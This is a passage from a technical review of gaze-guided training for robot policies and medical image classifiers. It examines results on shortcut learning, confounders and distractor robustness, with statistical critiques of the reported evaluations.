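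The gaze predictors determined which parts of the training images to mix with fractal patterns. The image stayed intact within 30 pixels of the predicted gaze point, and beyond that the original image's weight in the mix decreased gradually (it was 0.61 at 130 pixels, before rescaling). The finished policies received ordinary images, so they lack the guarantee that a crop gives, but wrong gaze predictions can harm them only during training.

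The researchers trained separate policies for picking up the fork and placing it in the cup, and tested each one 16 times in familiar scenes and 16 times with distractors. The table gives their success rates in percent. In the hand-marked row, a person marked the correct gaze point.

| Source of gaze | Pick, familiar | Place, familiar | Pick, distractors | Place, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
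| None | 43.8 | 93.8 | 18.8 | 37.5 |
| Marked by hand | 75.0 | 100.0 | 75.0 | 100.0 |
| Natural handling | 75.0 | 100.0 | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Handheld gripper | 75.0 | 31.3 | 75.0 | 18.8 |
| Hand-guided arm | 37.5 | 62.5 | 31.3 | 50.0 |
| Leader-follower teleoperation | 0.0 | 18.8 | 0.0 | 18.8 |

With distractors, natural gaze raised pick success from 18.8% to 68.8%. The 95% Wilson intervals are roughly 7–43% and 44–86%, so the improvement is probably real but its size is very uncertain. The shift-specific gains are 18.8 points for picking and 37.5 for placing. Their average of 28 points is far larger than in the other robot studies, but its standard error is about 14 points. The gain for placing may also be inflated, because the policy without gaze succeeded in 15 of 16 familiar trials, which left almost no room for improvement there.

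The harm from teleoperation gaze is clearest in familiar scenes, where the policy without gaze picked up the fork 7 times and placed it 15 times, compared with 0 and 3 times for the policy trained on teleoperation gaze. With distractors, the policy trained on teleoperation gaze succeeded in 0 of 16 picks and the one without gaze in 3, a difference that could easily be chance.

Adding distractors only slightly reduced the success of the policies trained with gaze, even the poor ones. The policy without gaze fell from 22 successes to 9 across both tasks, while the policy trained with gaze from the hand-guided arm fell from 16 to 13, and the one trained with gaze from the handheld gripper fell from 17 to 15. This suggests that the policies learned to ignore unfamiliar objects from the fractal patterns, while whether they could do the task at all depended on how accurate the gaze was. Training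 a policy with fractal patterns around randomly chosen points would test this, but the study didn't include such a policy. The policies also didn't need an eye tracker, since hand-marked points worked at least as well as natural gaze in every test.

### What the operator needs to see

The study weakens the assumption that gaze marks the causes of an action, though not because operators looked at confounders. Someone steering a remote arm has good reason to watch the gripper. It lags behind their hand, and they can't feel whether it has touched anything, so its position affects what they do next. If they were using their own hands, they would sense where their hands were without looking.

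But the policy already gets the gripper's position from the robot's joint sensors. It needs the camera to find the fork, which the operator may have located with a glance or in peripheral vision. Gaze shows what a person had to look at given what they already knew from other sources, so a policy with different sensors may need to look elsewhere.

The failures may have causes besides the operators' gaze. Each predictor learned from video recorded by the glasses, then predicted gaze in the robot's demonstration images without further training. Ishida and colleagues blame this transfer for the surprisingly poor placing results with the handheld gripper. It may also have contributed to the failures with teleoperation gaze, since those operators watched the robot from a distance. Even if they had looked only at the gripper, the fork should still have been mostly intact in the training images at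 the moment of grasping, because the two are close together then.

### Why GazeAct still gained from teleoperation

Pani and colleagues used the same ALOHA teleoperation system for GazeAct, but training on their operators' gaze clearly helped. They don't report how often the operators watched the gripper, so the gaze data may have been better, or the method may have worked despite flaws in the data.

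The display is one possible reason. GazeAct recorded gaze on the robot's own camera images during the demonstrations that trained the policy, so no predictor was needed to estimate where people would have looked from another viewpoint. Operators could also switch to a wrist camera for the grasp. In that close-up view, the gripper and the object are often near each other, so a look at one may also mark much of the other.

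The policies also differed. GazeAct started from a VLA that had been extensively pretrained on robot tasks and could already recognize many objects. The Toyota policies had to learn what a fork looked like from only 40 demonstrations, and badly placed fractal patterns corrupted some of them.

Finally, GazeAct's penalty had a very small weight and didn't alter the image, so the policy could ignore gaze that conflicted with the demonstrated movements. With a much larger weight, the penalty hurt performance too.

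A policy that can ignore bad gaze can also keep using a confounder, which may explain why GazeAct's gaze gave no special protection in changed scenes. But those scenes included moved objects as well as distractors, and hiding the background doesn't directly help with moved objects. To separate these explanations, researchers could record natural and teleoperation gaze for the same tasks, then train the same kind of policy on each, once with the penalty and once with scrambled images.

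## Robot attention targets made without recording anyone's eyes

If software can mark the relevant parts of an image as well as an eye tracker can, the marks don't have to come from human gaze, though gaze is still a convenient source. Researchers have tried using a vision-language model to identify the objects that matter, blurring parts of the image to see which ones a policy depends on, and using rewards to train a movable camera to find useful views.

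### Asking a model which objects matter

*AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) used the first approach. All four GABRIL researchers worked on it, and its driving tests used GABRIL's recordings.

A vision-language model first summarizes the task and lists the objects that might appear, based on a sample of frames from a demonstration. A detector then finds those objects in every frame. Each time an object enters or leaves the view, the vision-language model receives the current frame, the expert's action and the visible objects, and picks the objects that matter for that action. For example, it should pick a pedestrian on the road but not one on the sidewalk.

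The method places a blurred spot on the center of each chosen object and adds fainter, wider spots where the objects were in the previous four frames. This gives a map g with values from 0 to 1, which enters the loss as

L = L_BC + λ · ‖(1 − g) ⊙ ψ²(o)‖

Here ψ(o) is the activity of the last convolutional layer, enlarged to the size of the image, and ⊙ means multiplying position by position. An activity of 2 contributes 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 where g is 0.9, and 4 where g is 0. Ignoring a chosen object is not penalized, which is the reverse of CGL in the Atari studies.

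The network can lower the penalty without changing where its activity is concentrated. If it halves all its activity and doubles the weights of the next layer, the penalty falls by three quarters and the actions stay the same. This is less of a problem for GABRIL because it rescales the activity to sum to one before comparing it with the gaze mask.

Gong and colleagues tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator, on ten routes from the training data and ten new ones, driving each route twice. The table gives the driving scores, where 100 is perfect. The scores for the best gaze method are approximate because they are calculated from the reported margins.

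| Method | Familiar routes | New routes |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 47.8 | 12.2 |
| AutoFocus-IL, current frame only | 49.8 | 16.0 |
| Best method with recorded gaze | about 60 | about 28 |
| AutoFocus-IL | 62.4 | 30.2 |

AutoFocus-IL did at least as well as the methods that used drivers' recorded gaze. Its lead of about 2 points is too small to show that it is better, because the lead would have a standard error of 4 to 6 points if the gaze method's scores were equally noisy. Its gain over behavior cloning was 3.4 points larger on new routes than on familiar ones, but that difference would have a standard error of about 7 points under the same assumption, so it is unclear whether the method helps more on new routes.

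In the second row of the table, removing the spots from earlier frames eliminates nearly all of the benefit, even though the vision-language model chose the same objects. The earlier spots may fill in for objects that the detector briefly missed. They also make the map much broader, because the oldest spots are more than twice as wide as the current one. The penalty therefore covers less of the image. Testing wider spots from the current frame alone would show whether this looser penalty explains the improvement.

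In another test, Gong's group printed icons for the previous steering, throttle and braking along the top of each frame, much like the number in the Atari games. AutoFocus-IL still scored highest, but its score on familiar routes fell from 62.4 to 44.7. The icons were well away from the road, so a penalty on activity outside it should have protected against them easily, but it did so only partly.

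The group also trained a robot arm to lift a carrot and pull a pot, without recording anyone's gaze, and ran 10 trials of each task per policy and condition. Across both tasks, AutoFocus-IL succeeded in 15 of 20 trials and behavior cloning in 7. With distracting objects in the background, the counts were 13 and 1. AutoFocus-IL's lead therefore grew by 20 percentage points, but the standard error of that increase is about 19 points. The demonstrations for the policies tested with distractors also included them, so the test doesn't show how the robot would cope with unfamiliar ones.

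The map depends on the vision-language model's judgment of what usually matters. If a driver brakes with both a pedestrian and a stopped car in view, the model has to infer which one prompted the braking, while gaze data might show it. The model also makes a new selection only when the set of visible objects changes, so a pedestrian already in view who steps off the curb may remain unmarked. The detector couldn't find the robot's gripper, so the group had to train another detector for it.

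### Blurring the image to find what a policy uses

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, derived the map from the policy itself. They started with π0.5, the model used in GazeAct, and trained it in three stages:

1. They trained it on demonstrations of the task until it predicted the actions well, then froze it.
2. They altered parts of the camera images and measured how much worse its predictions became. A small additional network, the gaze head, learned to predict which regions mattered most.
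3. They froze the gaze head and trained the policy further, with a penalty for attention that differed from the gaze head's map.

The score for a region S is

r(S) = L_act(image with S altered) − L_act(original image)

where L_act is the error in predicting the demonstrated action. Suppose the error is 0.002 on the original image, 0.010 with the hole for a straw blurred, and 0.003 with a patch of table blurred. The hole scores 0.008 and the table 0.001, so the gaze head learns to put far more weight on the hole.

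Testing every region would be slow, so each training step blurs only two small blocks per camera, each covering four of the 256 image patches. The method also blacks out one whole camera at a time to measure how much each view matters, information that GazeAct discards by treating all three cameras alike. The final penalty also differs from GazeAct's. It applies to attention from the action-producing part of the model to the image, whereas GazeAct's applies to attention from the instruction.

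This tests causal relevance more directly than gaze does. An eye tracker records that someone looked at the hole, but not whether looking affected the movement. Zhu's group changes one region and observes the effect while keeping everything else the same, including the random noise used in the prediction.

But the scores measure how blurring affects the policy, which may be using the wrong features. If the driving policy brakes when the dashboard light comes on, blurring the light would ruin its predictions. The light would then get a high score, and the third stage would train the policy to attend to it even more. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the initial policy's biases can persist, and that blurring creates unnatural images that may distort the scores.

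A perfect initial policy wouldn't remove the problem. Zhu's group shows that, for squared error and ideal predictors, the value of a region is

V(S) = E‖Ŷ − Ŷ₋S‖²

where Ŷ is the best prediction from the whole image and Ŷ₋S the best prediction without region S. This is positive whenever the region helps predict the action, whether or not it caused the expert to act. A dashboard light that adds any information about braking has positive value. Conversely, if two traffic lights show the same red, blurring either one changes nothing, and both score zero.

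Recorded gaze could complement this procedure. If a region strongly affects the policy but the expert never looked at it, the region might be a confounder, or the expert might have seen it peripherally.

### ActGaze's gains and its 20-trial tests

ActGaze succeeded in 183 of 200 trials on four precise tasks, such as inserting a hose and plugging in a connector, compared with 154 for the original policy, which had a similar amount of training. The 14.5-point gain has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so it is unlikely to be chance variation between trials. On images where people had marked the relevant regions, the share of the policy's attention inside those regions rose from 16.3% to 35.7%.

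Zhu and colleagues also compared ActGaze with two methods that learn from machine-drawn boxes around the relevant region. One predicts the box before it acts, and the other learns to reconstruct the contents of the box. In 40 trials each across two tasks, the first method succeeded 55.0% of the time, the second 62.5%, and ActGaze 87.5%. In a separate session, the policy without any added target had succeeded in 73% of trials on the same two tasks, so the boxes may not have helped. A box around a metal plate only roughly locates the 5-millimeter hole that the robot has to hit.

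Without the blurring step, the gaze head produced a nearly uniform map, and success on two tasks fell from 92.5% to 37.5%. The uniform target in GazeAct also hurt performance. These results make it unlikely that just any attention penalty would have produced ActGaze's gains.

These results come from familiar conditions. Zhu and colleagues tested changed conditions on only one task, assembling LEGO bricks, with 20 trials per policy. They scattered other bricks around the target in one test and shone a strong lamp on the scene in another.

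| Policy | Familiar scene | Clutter | Strong light |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 18/20 | 13/20 | 11/20 |
| ActGaze | 19/20 | 15/20 | 11/20 |

They conclude that the method helps against distracting objects but not against changes that affect the whole image. This is plausible, since a lamp also changes how the target brick looks, but the trials can't establish it. If both policies truly succeeded 70% of the time in clutter, their success counts would still differ by two or more about 60% of the time. The 95% interval for the 10-point gain in clutter is roughly −18 to 38 points. The lighting result is compatible with either a 30-point benefit or a 30-point harm. The shift-specific gain in clutter is 5 points, with a standard error of about 17.

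Reliably detecting a true rise from 65% to 75% would take about 330 trials per policy. The original policy's success rate on this task also varied between tests in familiar conditions (78%, 88% and 90%), a spread as large as the supposed effect of ActGaze in clutter.

### Rewarding an eye for useful views

In *Eye, Robot*, Kerr, Hari and colleagues (2025) trained a robot, EyeRobot, to choose where to look without examples of human gaze. Its camera sits on a motorized mount that turns like an eyeball. To collect training data, a person demonstrates each task by remote control while a 360-degree camera films the surroundings. Software can then replay the demonstration as a camera facing any direction would have seen it.

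During each replay, an eye policy chooses where to look, and a hand policy predicts the next second of arm movement from the resulting view. The hand policy learns by behavior cloning. The eye policy learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward increases as the predicted path gets closer to the demonstrated one. The two policies have to train together because the useful views change as the hand policy improves.

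The reward therefore measures how well the robot predicts the demonstrations and doesn't directly measure whether it completes the task. De Haan and colleagues' experiments showed that a policy can predict demonstrations well and still perform the task badly. If a misleading cue predicts the arm's movement, this reward encourages the eye to look at it.

Kerr and colleagues saw a related failure, which they call blind grasping. When searching for a towel, the robot sometimes looked left, saw none, and reached for an average position on the right without looking there. They attribute this to few demonstrations at the edges of the workspace.

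The evidence on distractors is a demonstration, with no counts. When image tokens were spread evenly over the view, the robot could lose track of an emergency-stop button as someone slowly moved a yellow cup nearby. With the same number of tokens arranged to give more detail in the center, it kept track of the button. Both versions had learned where to look by the same method, so the comparison supports foveation but doesn't test the benefit of learned gaze.

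### What happens when the eye picks the wrong object

*EyeRobot 2.0* (Hari, Kerr and colleagues, 2026) replaces the moving eyeball with a fixed stereo camera and turns the two views in software. It also splits the training into two stages. First, a gaze policy learns to look at any named object and is rewarded for getting closer to the object's 3D position. Then a second network learns which object to name at each stage of the task and is rewarded for accurate arm predictions. This network sees only the positions of the robot's arms and chooses from a list of objects that people prepare for each task.

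The group scattered colorful objects on the table in three tasks and ran 25 trials of each. The table adds up the successes.

| Policy | First grasp | Whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed stereo view | 12/75 | 0/75 |
| Fixed view and wrist cameras | 35/75 | 8/75 |
| EyeRobot 2.0 | 56/75 | 17/75 |

EyeRobot 2.0 was clearly the best of the three, but distractors still cut its average success rate on these tasks from 83% to 23%. The policy usually reached for the right object when its gaze was on that object, and most of its missed grasps happened when it was looking in the wrong place. Gaze-based crops had the same weakness here, even though the gaze policy was trained without human eye movements.

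For one of the tasks, picking up a teabag, the reported figures allow a comparison with the fixed view both with and without distractors. EyeRobot 2.0 grasped the teabag in every trial without distractors and in 52% with them, while the fixed-view policy fell from 32% to 12%. The shift-specific gain is −28 points, with a standard error of about 15, meaning that distractors lowered EyeRobot 2.0's success rate by 28 points more. Its advantage with distractors therefore comes mainly from its higher success rate overall. However, the fixed-view policy could fall by at most 32 points, and it kept a smaller share of its original success rate.

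The robot doesn't always learn to look at what matters for its next movement. While handling a marker pen, it sometimes looked at a pencil pouch that had been roughly straight ahead in all the demonstrations. Hari and colleagues interpret this as using the pouch as an anchor. That makes sense for this robot, because it calculates its arm movements relative to the point it is looking at. But the habit could cause problems if someone moved the pouch.

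Simulated tests suggest that much of the benefit comes from this coordinate system. The full method succeeded in 74% of trials, but in only 53% when it expressed movements relative to the room, about the same as with no gaze at all. When the robot looked at one object throughout, it succeeded in 69% of trials with the best choice of object and 50% with the worst. Choosing a good object therefore mattered a lot, while learning when to switch added only 5 points on these simple tasks.

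### Machine-made targets against recorded gaze

The table compares these methods with the predicted gaze that GazeAct used as a control.

| Source of the target | What it needs | Likely error | Test against recorded gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoFocus-IL | A vision-language model and an object detector | Marks a plausible object that didn't prompt the action | Same drives, different losses |
| ActGaze | A policy that already predicts the actions well | Marks a confounder the policy already uses | None |
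| EyeRobot and EyeRobot 2.0 | Demonstrations that allow other views; for 2.0, also a list of objects | Looks at whatever best predicts the movement | None |
| Predicted gaze in GazeAct | A network trained on other people's gaze | Marks where people usually look, not where this operator looked | Same tasks, same loss |

In GazeAct, the only matched comparison, Pani and colleagues found that recorded gaze beat predicted gaze by 6.3 points. AutoFocus-IL's result slightly favors maps made without recorded gaze, but its loss differs from those of the gaze methods, so the loss may explain the result even if the maps are worse than human gaze. Recorded gaze isn't always the better target. Ishida and colleagues found that gaze from some demonstration devices could make a policy worse than one trained without gaze, and the best driving model in Biswas's study learned from synthetic gaze.

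Recorded gaze is hardest to replace when the useful place to look is empty. In the ball-catching task, operators looked ahead to the meeting point, but AutoFocus-IL would mark the ball. ActGaze would probably miss the meeting point too, because blurring an empty patch of table is unlikely to change a policy's prediction.

The CARLA driving dataset that Banayeeanzade and colleagues collected already includes the drivers' gaze, so Gong's group could run a matched test without new recordings. They could train the same model twice with the same loss, once on the gaze masks and once on the machine-made maps.

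## Medical image classifiers trained on doctors' gaze

Radiologists already look at images on a screen, so recording their gaze takes little extra effort. An eye tracker fits under the monitor and typically costs less than $300, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Mining Gaze for Contrastive Learning toward Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*. The recordings could replace the marks experts make to show where the disease is on an image. These marks are expensive and few datasets include them, whereas software can extract the diagnosis from a written report.

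Medical classifiers also have well-documented shortcuts, and some involve parts of the image that a radiologist would ignore.

### A pneumonia detector that recognized the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a model on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the NIH Clinical Center. They measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from a hospital network in Indiana.

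Much of the higher figure came from telling the two hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's, so about 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Consider all pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without. A program that scored images only by hospital, with Mount Sinai's higher, would rank about 73% of these pairs correctly and tie on another 25%. Ties count half, so its AUC would be about 0.86, close to the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured. Within each hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, their network's AUC was only 0.805 and 0.733.

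*Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the shortcut as a metal token in the corner of the scan. Gaze would be a good remedy for a shortcut like that, but it may not remove others. Another of Zech's networks could identify the hospital in over 99.9% of images, and many parts of the image contributed to its answer. Some of those cues may lie in the lungs, where a gaze map can't separate them from disease.

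Zech's group found that a simpler remedy did help, which was to sample the training images so that both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate. Performance in Indiana was then no longer significantly worse, but the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so this test could have missed a moderate drop.

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (a pneumothorax) by inserting a drain, and *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists these drains among the features that classifiers have exploited. A classifier that relies on drains finds patients whom doctors have already treated and may miss those who still need treatment. Training on gaze may not fix this either, because the drain lies close to the collapsed lung and radiologists check its position.

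### A few readers behind many results

Four collections of gaze data recur in this research.

| Images | Number with gaze | Readers | What they were doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (Karargyris and colleagues, 2021) | 1,083 | 1 radiologist | Dictating a report |
| Chest X-rays (REFLACX, main phase) | About 2,500 | 5 radiologists | Dictating a report |
| Chest X-rays (SIIM-ACR) | 1,170 | 3 radiologists | Looking for a pneumothorax |
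| Mammograms (INbreast) | 410 | 1 radiologist | Assessing masses |

Studies of gaze and medical images typically record only a few readers. *When Eye-Tracking Meets Machine Learning* (Moradizeyveh, Tabassum and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 31 such studies, many of which relied on a single radiologist. A classifier trained on one person's gaze may learn that person's habits along with the signs of disease.

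Experts agree only moderately about where to look and when. In *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), which presents the language model GazeX, five radiologists read the same 41 chest X-rays, and the correlations between their gaze paths averaged 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically. All five looked longest at the central parts of the chest, so a fixed map highlighting the same central area in every X-ray would reproduce some of what their gaze had in common.

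The gaze map also depends on the reading task. When a doctor looks only for a pneumothorax, the map covers that one disease. A doctor dictating a full report scans nearly the whole image, including many healthy areas, and the combined map doesn't show which finding each look belongs to.

### How long and how widely doctors look

*Improving Sample Complexity with Observational Supervision* (2019), an early paper from Stanford, penalized a network when the image regions that influenced it differed from those the labeler had looked at longest. The method resembled the attention-alignment losses used with robots.

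Two years later, in *Observational Supervision for Medical Image Classification using Gaze Data*, the same group (Saab, Hooper and colleagues, 2021) reduced each gaze recording to a few numbers, such as the total viewing time, the number of places viewed, and the longest time spent on any one area. These numbers differ between healthy and abnormal images. For example, doctors look at fewer places in abnormal images.

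The gaze measurements contain a surprising amount of information about the diagnosis. The group used a small set of diagnosed images to learn how the measurements differed between diagnoses, then labeled the other training images from gaze alone. A pneumothorax classifier trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.766, compared with 0.815 for one trained on real diagnoses.

When diagnoses were available, the network learned to predict both the diagnosis and one feature of the gaze recording. It needed no gaze data at test time. The table gives the average AUC over ten training runs, and its last column shows the group's earlier penalty.

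| Task | Diagnoses only | With a gaze feature to predict | With the 2019 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, chest X-ray | 0.815 | 0.830 | 0.783 |
| Any abnormality, chest X-ray | 0.838 | 0.843 | 0.829 |
| Metastases, brain MRI | 0.784 | 0.808 | 0.653 |

The gain for pneumothorax is larger than the variation between training runs, but the gain for general abnormalities is well within it. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because the group reports the most helpful of three gaze features for each task. In the MRI task, predicting the total viewing time lowered the AUC by 0.049. The gaze data for that task came from researchers trained by a radiologist, not from doctors.

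Penalizing the network for focusing on the wrong part of the image made it worse in all three tasks. In two of them, the feature that helped was the longest time a doctor spent looking at one neighborhood of the image. That feature doesn't record where the neighborhood was, so the gain can't come from showing the network where to focus. The feature probably works more like a second, finer-grained label for how strongly something held the doctor's attention.

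This kind of label can also mislead, because people look longer at things that are hard to judge. The classifier trained on gaze alone found more of the small pneumothoraxes than the one trained on diagnoses, but it missed more of the large ones. Saab and colleagues suggest that readers spend longer examining the small ones. A large one may need only a glance, so in a heatmap weighted by viewing time, healthy tissue that is hard to interpret can be brighter than obvious disease.

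### Matching the evidence for a diagnosis

*Follow My Eye* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) returned to the idea of showing the network where to look, using gaze from two radiologists. The network graded knee osteoarthritis on X-rays from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe).

The method compares gaze with a class activation map, which shows how much each position contributes to the score for a grade c:

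A_c(x, y) = Σₖ w_k,c · f_k(x, y)

Here f_k(x, y) is the activity of feature k at position (x, y), and w_k,c is the weight of that feature in the score for grade c. In this network, the score is the average of the map. Because the map already includes the final weights, no later layer can amplify weak activity at a place nobody had looked at, as one could with GABRIL's loss. Something outside the gaze region can still affect the score, because the activity at one position depends on a wide area of the image around it.

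The penalty has a trainable setting, σ:

L_gaze = m / (2σ²) + ln σ

where m is the average squared difference between the gaze map and the activation map. For a given m, the loss is lowest when σ² = m. If m is 0.04, the mismatch therefore gets a weight of 1/0.08 = 12.5, and if m is 0.25, it gets a weight of 2. Gaze maps that the network can't match automatically count for less. But there is one σ for the whole dataset, so the loss can't discount a single bad recording.

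A standard network trained on 400 images labeled with diagnoses reached 49.3% accuracy. Adding gaze maps for 100 of those images raised accuracy to 54.2%. Adding 200 more labeled images instead, without gaze maps, raised it slightly more, to 55.0%. Across three networks and five amounts of training data, gaze maps improved accuracy in all 15 comparisons, by an average of 3.2 percentage points.

This is good evidence that gaze helps when labels are scarce, but it isn't evidence about shortcuts, because the 1,000 test images came from the same osteoarthritis study as the training images. Wang and colleagues also report no test with shuffled gaze or a central spot. A central spot would be an especially useful control because the signs of the disease usually appear in the same part of a knee X-ray.

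### The price of a drawn outline

The knee study did test one demanding substitute for gaze by training the network on boxes that the same radiologists drew around the abnormal areas. Averaged over four amounts of training data, accuracy was 56.3% with neither boxes nor gaze maps, 58.6% with 100 boxes and 58.8% with 100 gaze maps. Doubling the number of gaze maps to 200 didn't improve accuracy, which was 58.3%.

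Some of these figures are doubtful. For 400 and 600 training images, the accuracy and error listed with 100 boxes are the same as those in another table for an unrelated method that uses no boxes. The paper also gives two different accuracies for the network trained on 600 images and 100 gaze maps. The safest reading is that boxes and gaze performed about equally well.

Gaze was faster to collect, taking 31% to 60% less time than drawing boxes, depending on the severity of the disease.

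A larger study of chest X-rays found gaze much less useful. Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2023), in *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation*, used the REFLACX recordings, in which five radiologists dictated reports and also drew ellipses around abnormalities. They matched the gaze to the dictation to work out which looks belonged to which disease. If a radiologist mentioned an opacity, for instance, the gaze map for opacity covered where the radiologist looked from at most 1.5 seconds before that sentence began until the mention.

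They trained their network on 1,724 images with gaze and about 187,500 others that had only diagnoses. Neither gaze nor the ellipses significantly changed how well the network detected disease, but gaze did help it show where the disease was. The overlap between the predicted and drawn regions, measured as their shared area divided by the total area they cover together, was about 0.26 with gaze. It dropped to about 0.19 when each map included gaze from the whole report. That is similar to the result with no location data, so the improvement depended on matching gaze to speech.

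Training on only 15% of the ellipses worked as well as training on all the gaze data, so one image with ellipses was as useful as about seven with gaze. If collecting gaze takes 40% to 69% as long as drawing, as in the knee study, seven recordings would take roughly three to five times as long as one drawing. This is only a rough estimate because the two studies differ so much, but it suggests that gaze saves time only when radiologists produce it during work they would do anyway.

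Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues also tried adding the penalty from the knee study, but it didn't help. Their own method didn't improve localization when they trained it on the Karargyris recordings. They suggest several possible reasons, including that they had tuned the method to their five radiologists and it didn't suit the single radiologist in the Karargyris dataset.

### Hiding what the radiologist ignored

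Ma and colleagues designed their transformer to prevent shortcuts. It divides an image into 196 patches and, during training, keeps the 49 that the radiologist looked at most and blanks out the rest. But before the last layer, it adds all the original patches back so that the network can use the background. This weakens the protection, because a border or marker that nobody looked at can still affect the diagnosis.

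On mammograms, the method raised accuracy from 83.1% to 92.8%, a gain of eight correct answers on a test set of about 83 cropped regions. An ordinary convolutional network trained without gaze scored 91.6%, one correct answer fewer than the gaze-trained transformer. The researchers split the data by cropped region rather than by patient, so the training and test sets may include regions from the same patient.

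On the pneumothorax X-rays, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 85.6% with gaze, but the AUC stayed about the same (0.745 without gaze, 0.741 with it). Accuracy can be misleading on this dataset, since always answering "no pneumothorax" would be right 77% of the time.

The group also tested a mask that kept the patches a model saliency map (Grad-CAM) marked as influential. On mammograms, it left accuracy unchanged but raised the AUC from 0.85 to about 0.90, roughly half the gain from the gaze mask, which reached 0.94. This is a weak control because a saliency map marks whatever the network already uses, including any shortcuts. Another mask kept a single square block around the spot the radiologist viewed most. Its accuracy on mammograms was 79.5%, lower than with no gaze, so the benefit depended heavily on how the researchers turned gaze into a mask. They report no random, central or shuffled masks.

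Their evidence on shortcuts comes from inspecting saliency maps. They judged that gaze had improved the map in 264 of the 410 mammograms, by moving it away from irrelevant areas or strengthening it over relevant ones. But the 410 mammograms were the whole dataset, including those used for training, and the paper doesn't report whether the people judging the maps knew which network had produced them. The researchers also didn't test the network at another hospital or on images with the suspected shortcut removed.

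Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze-directed Vision GNN for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Medical Image*, point out that a network guided by gaze only during training may still use shortcuts on new images. Their network therefore predicts a gaze map for each image and uses it to determine which patches to link. Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 87.2% on the pneumothorax X-rays and from 75.7% to 85.1% on the Karargyris X-rays. Their evidence about shortcuts again consists of saliency maps. The gaze predictor also learned from the same images as the classifier, so it too could fail at a new hospital.

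Wu and colleagues' comparison with older methods shows that published scores can be a poor guide to the effect of gaze. On the pneumothorax X-rays, they list AUCs of 0.82 to 0.86 for convolutional networks without gaze and 0.70 to 0.73 for the same networks with the knee study's gaze penalty. Ma's group had found about 0.69 to 0.73 both with and without the penalty. The two papers' scores with gaze are similar, but those without it differ by more than 0.1, so the apparent harm from gaze in Wu's results probably comes from differences in how the two groups trained or evaluated the networks.

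### Pairing images that doctors read alike

Zhao and colleagues used gaze before the network learned any diagnoses. In contrastive pretraining, a network usually learns to give similar internal features to two altered copies of the same image. Their method also pairs different images if the radiologist's gaze was similar on both. They had noticed, for example, that gaze tended to scatter over benign breast masses and concentrate on malignant ones.

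They added these pairs to three pretraining methods, each with three networks. Accuracy on mammograms rose in all nine combinations, by 1.8 percentage points on average. On dental X-rays, gaze raised accuracy by 1.5 to 4 points, but only one of the three networks exceeded the 66% accuracy of calling every image abnormal.

Pairing images by diagnosis instead of gaze gave lower accuracy in all six comparisons. The researchers attribute this partly to the small number of diagnoses, which creates too many pairs, including some between images that look very different. They didn't test shuffled gaze with the same number of pairs. That control matters because the results depended on the similarity threshold for pairing gaze patterns, which also determines the number of pairs.

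As in the Stanford study, the location of the gaze seems to have mattered little. A measure based only on how long the radiologist looked and how widely the gaze spread gave an accuracy of 86.5%. Adding the positions and order of the fixations gave 87.6%, a difference within the variation between runs. The test images again came from the same collections as the training images.

### Giving the classifier the doctor's gaze

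More recent work has gone back to using gaze as an input. *FixationFormer* (Beckmann and Risse, 2026) turns each fixation into a token that encodes its position, start time and duration. Image patches can then attend to these tokens through cross-attention, so the network can use the order in which the radiologist looked at parts of the image.

The better of their two versions reached an accuracy of 84.1% on the Karargyris X-rays, 86.4% on the pneumothorax X-rays and 70.1% on REFLACX. GazeGNN, the previous best method on the Karargyris data, had a published accuracy of 83.2%, but it averaged 71.0% when Beckmann and Risse retrained it under their own protocol. The change in training procedure therefore lowered its accuracy by 12 points, more than most of the gains researchers have attributed to gaze.

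High accuracy is also harder to interpret when the classifier receives a doctor's gaze at test time. In Saab's study, a few gaze statistics alone separated pneumothorax images from the others with an AUC of about 0.80. A classifier that receives the gaze can therefore partly infer what the radiologist concluded. Such a classifier may help catch a radiologist's mistakes, but its accuracy doesn't show that it has become better at reading X-rays. It also can't help with an image that no radiologist has read yet.

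### Testing without the drain

Researchers could test whether training on gaze makes a classifier rely less on chest drains to detect a pneumothorax. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* comes with labels showing which pneumothorax images in part of a large public collection contain a drain. They could train separate versions of the same classifier with real gaze, shuffled gaze, drawn outlines or no location data, then compare how well each detects a pneumothorax with and without a drain. If gaze reduces reliance on drains, it should improve detection most in pneumothorax patients without a drain.

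A newer technique could show whether training on gaze also changes the network's internal features. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) breaks down the internal activity of a chest X-ray model into separate features. An AI model then rates each feature, based on the image patches where it is most active, from 0 (clear evidence of pneumothorax) to 10 (clearly spurious, such as a drain, a wire or printed text). Comparing classifiers trained with and without gaze in this way could show whether gaze makes the diagnosis depend less on the spurious features. A saliency map can't show this when a drain and a collapsed lung overlap.

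## Chest X-ray language models trained on where radiologists attend

The classifiers in the previous section output a diagnosis. Many newer chest X-ray systems are vision-language models, which take an image and write a report or answer questions about it. Because these models write text, researchers can train them to write down where a radiologist would look. They can also use gaze to shape the models' internal features, as with the classifiers. Three systems from 2026 cover both approaches.

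### Gaze for fewer than 1% of the images

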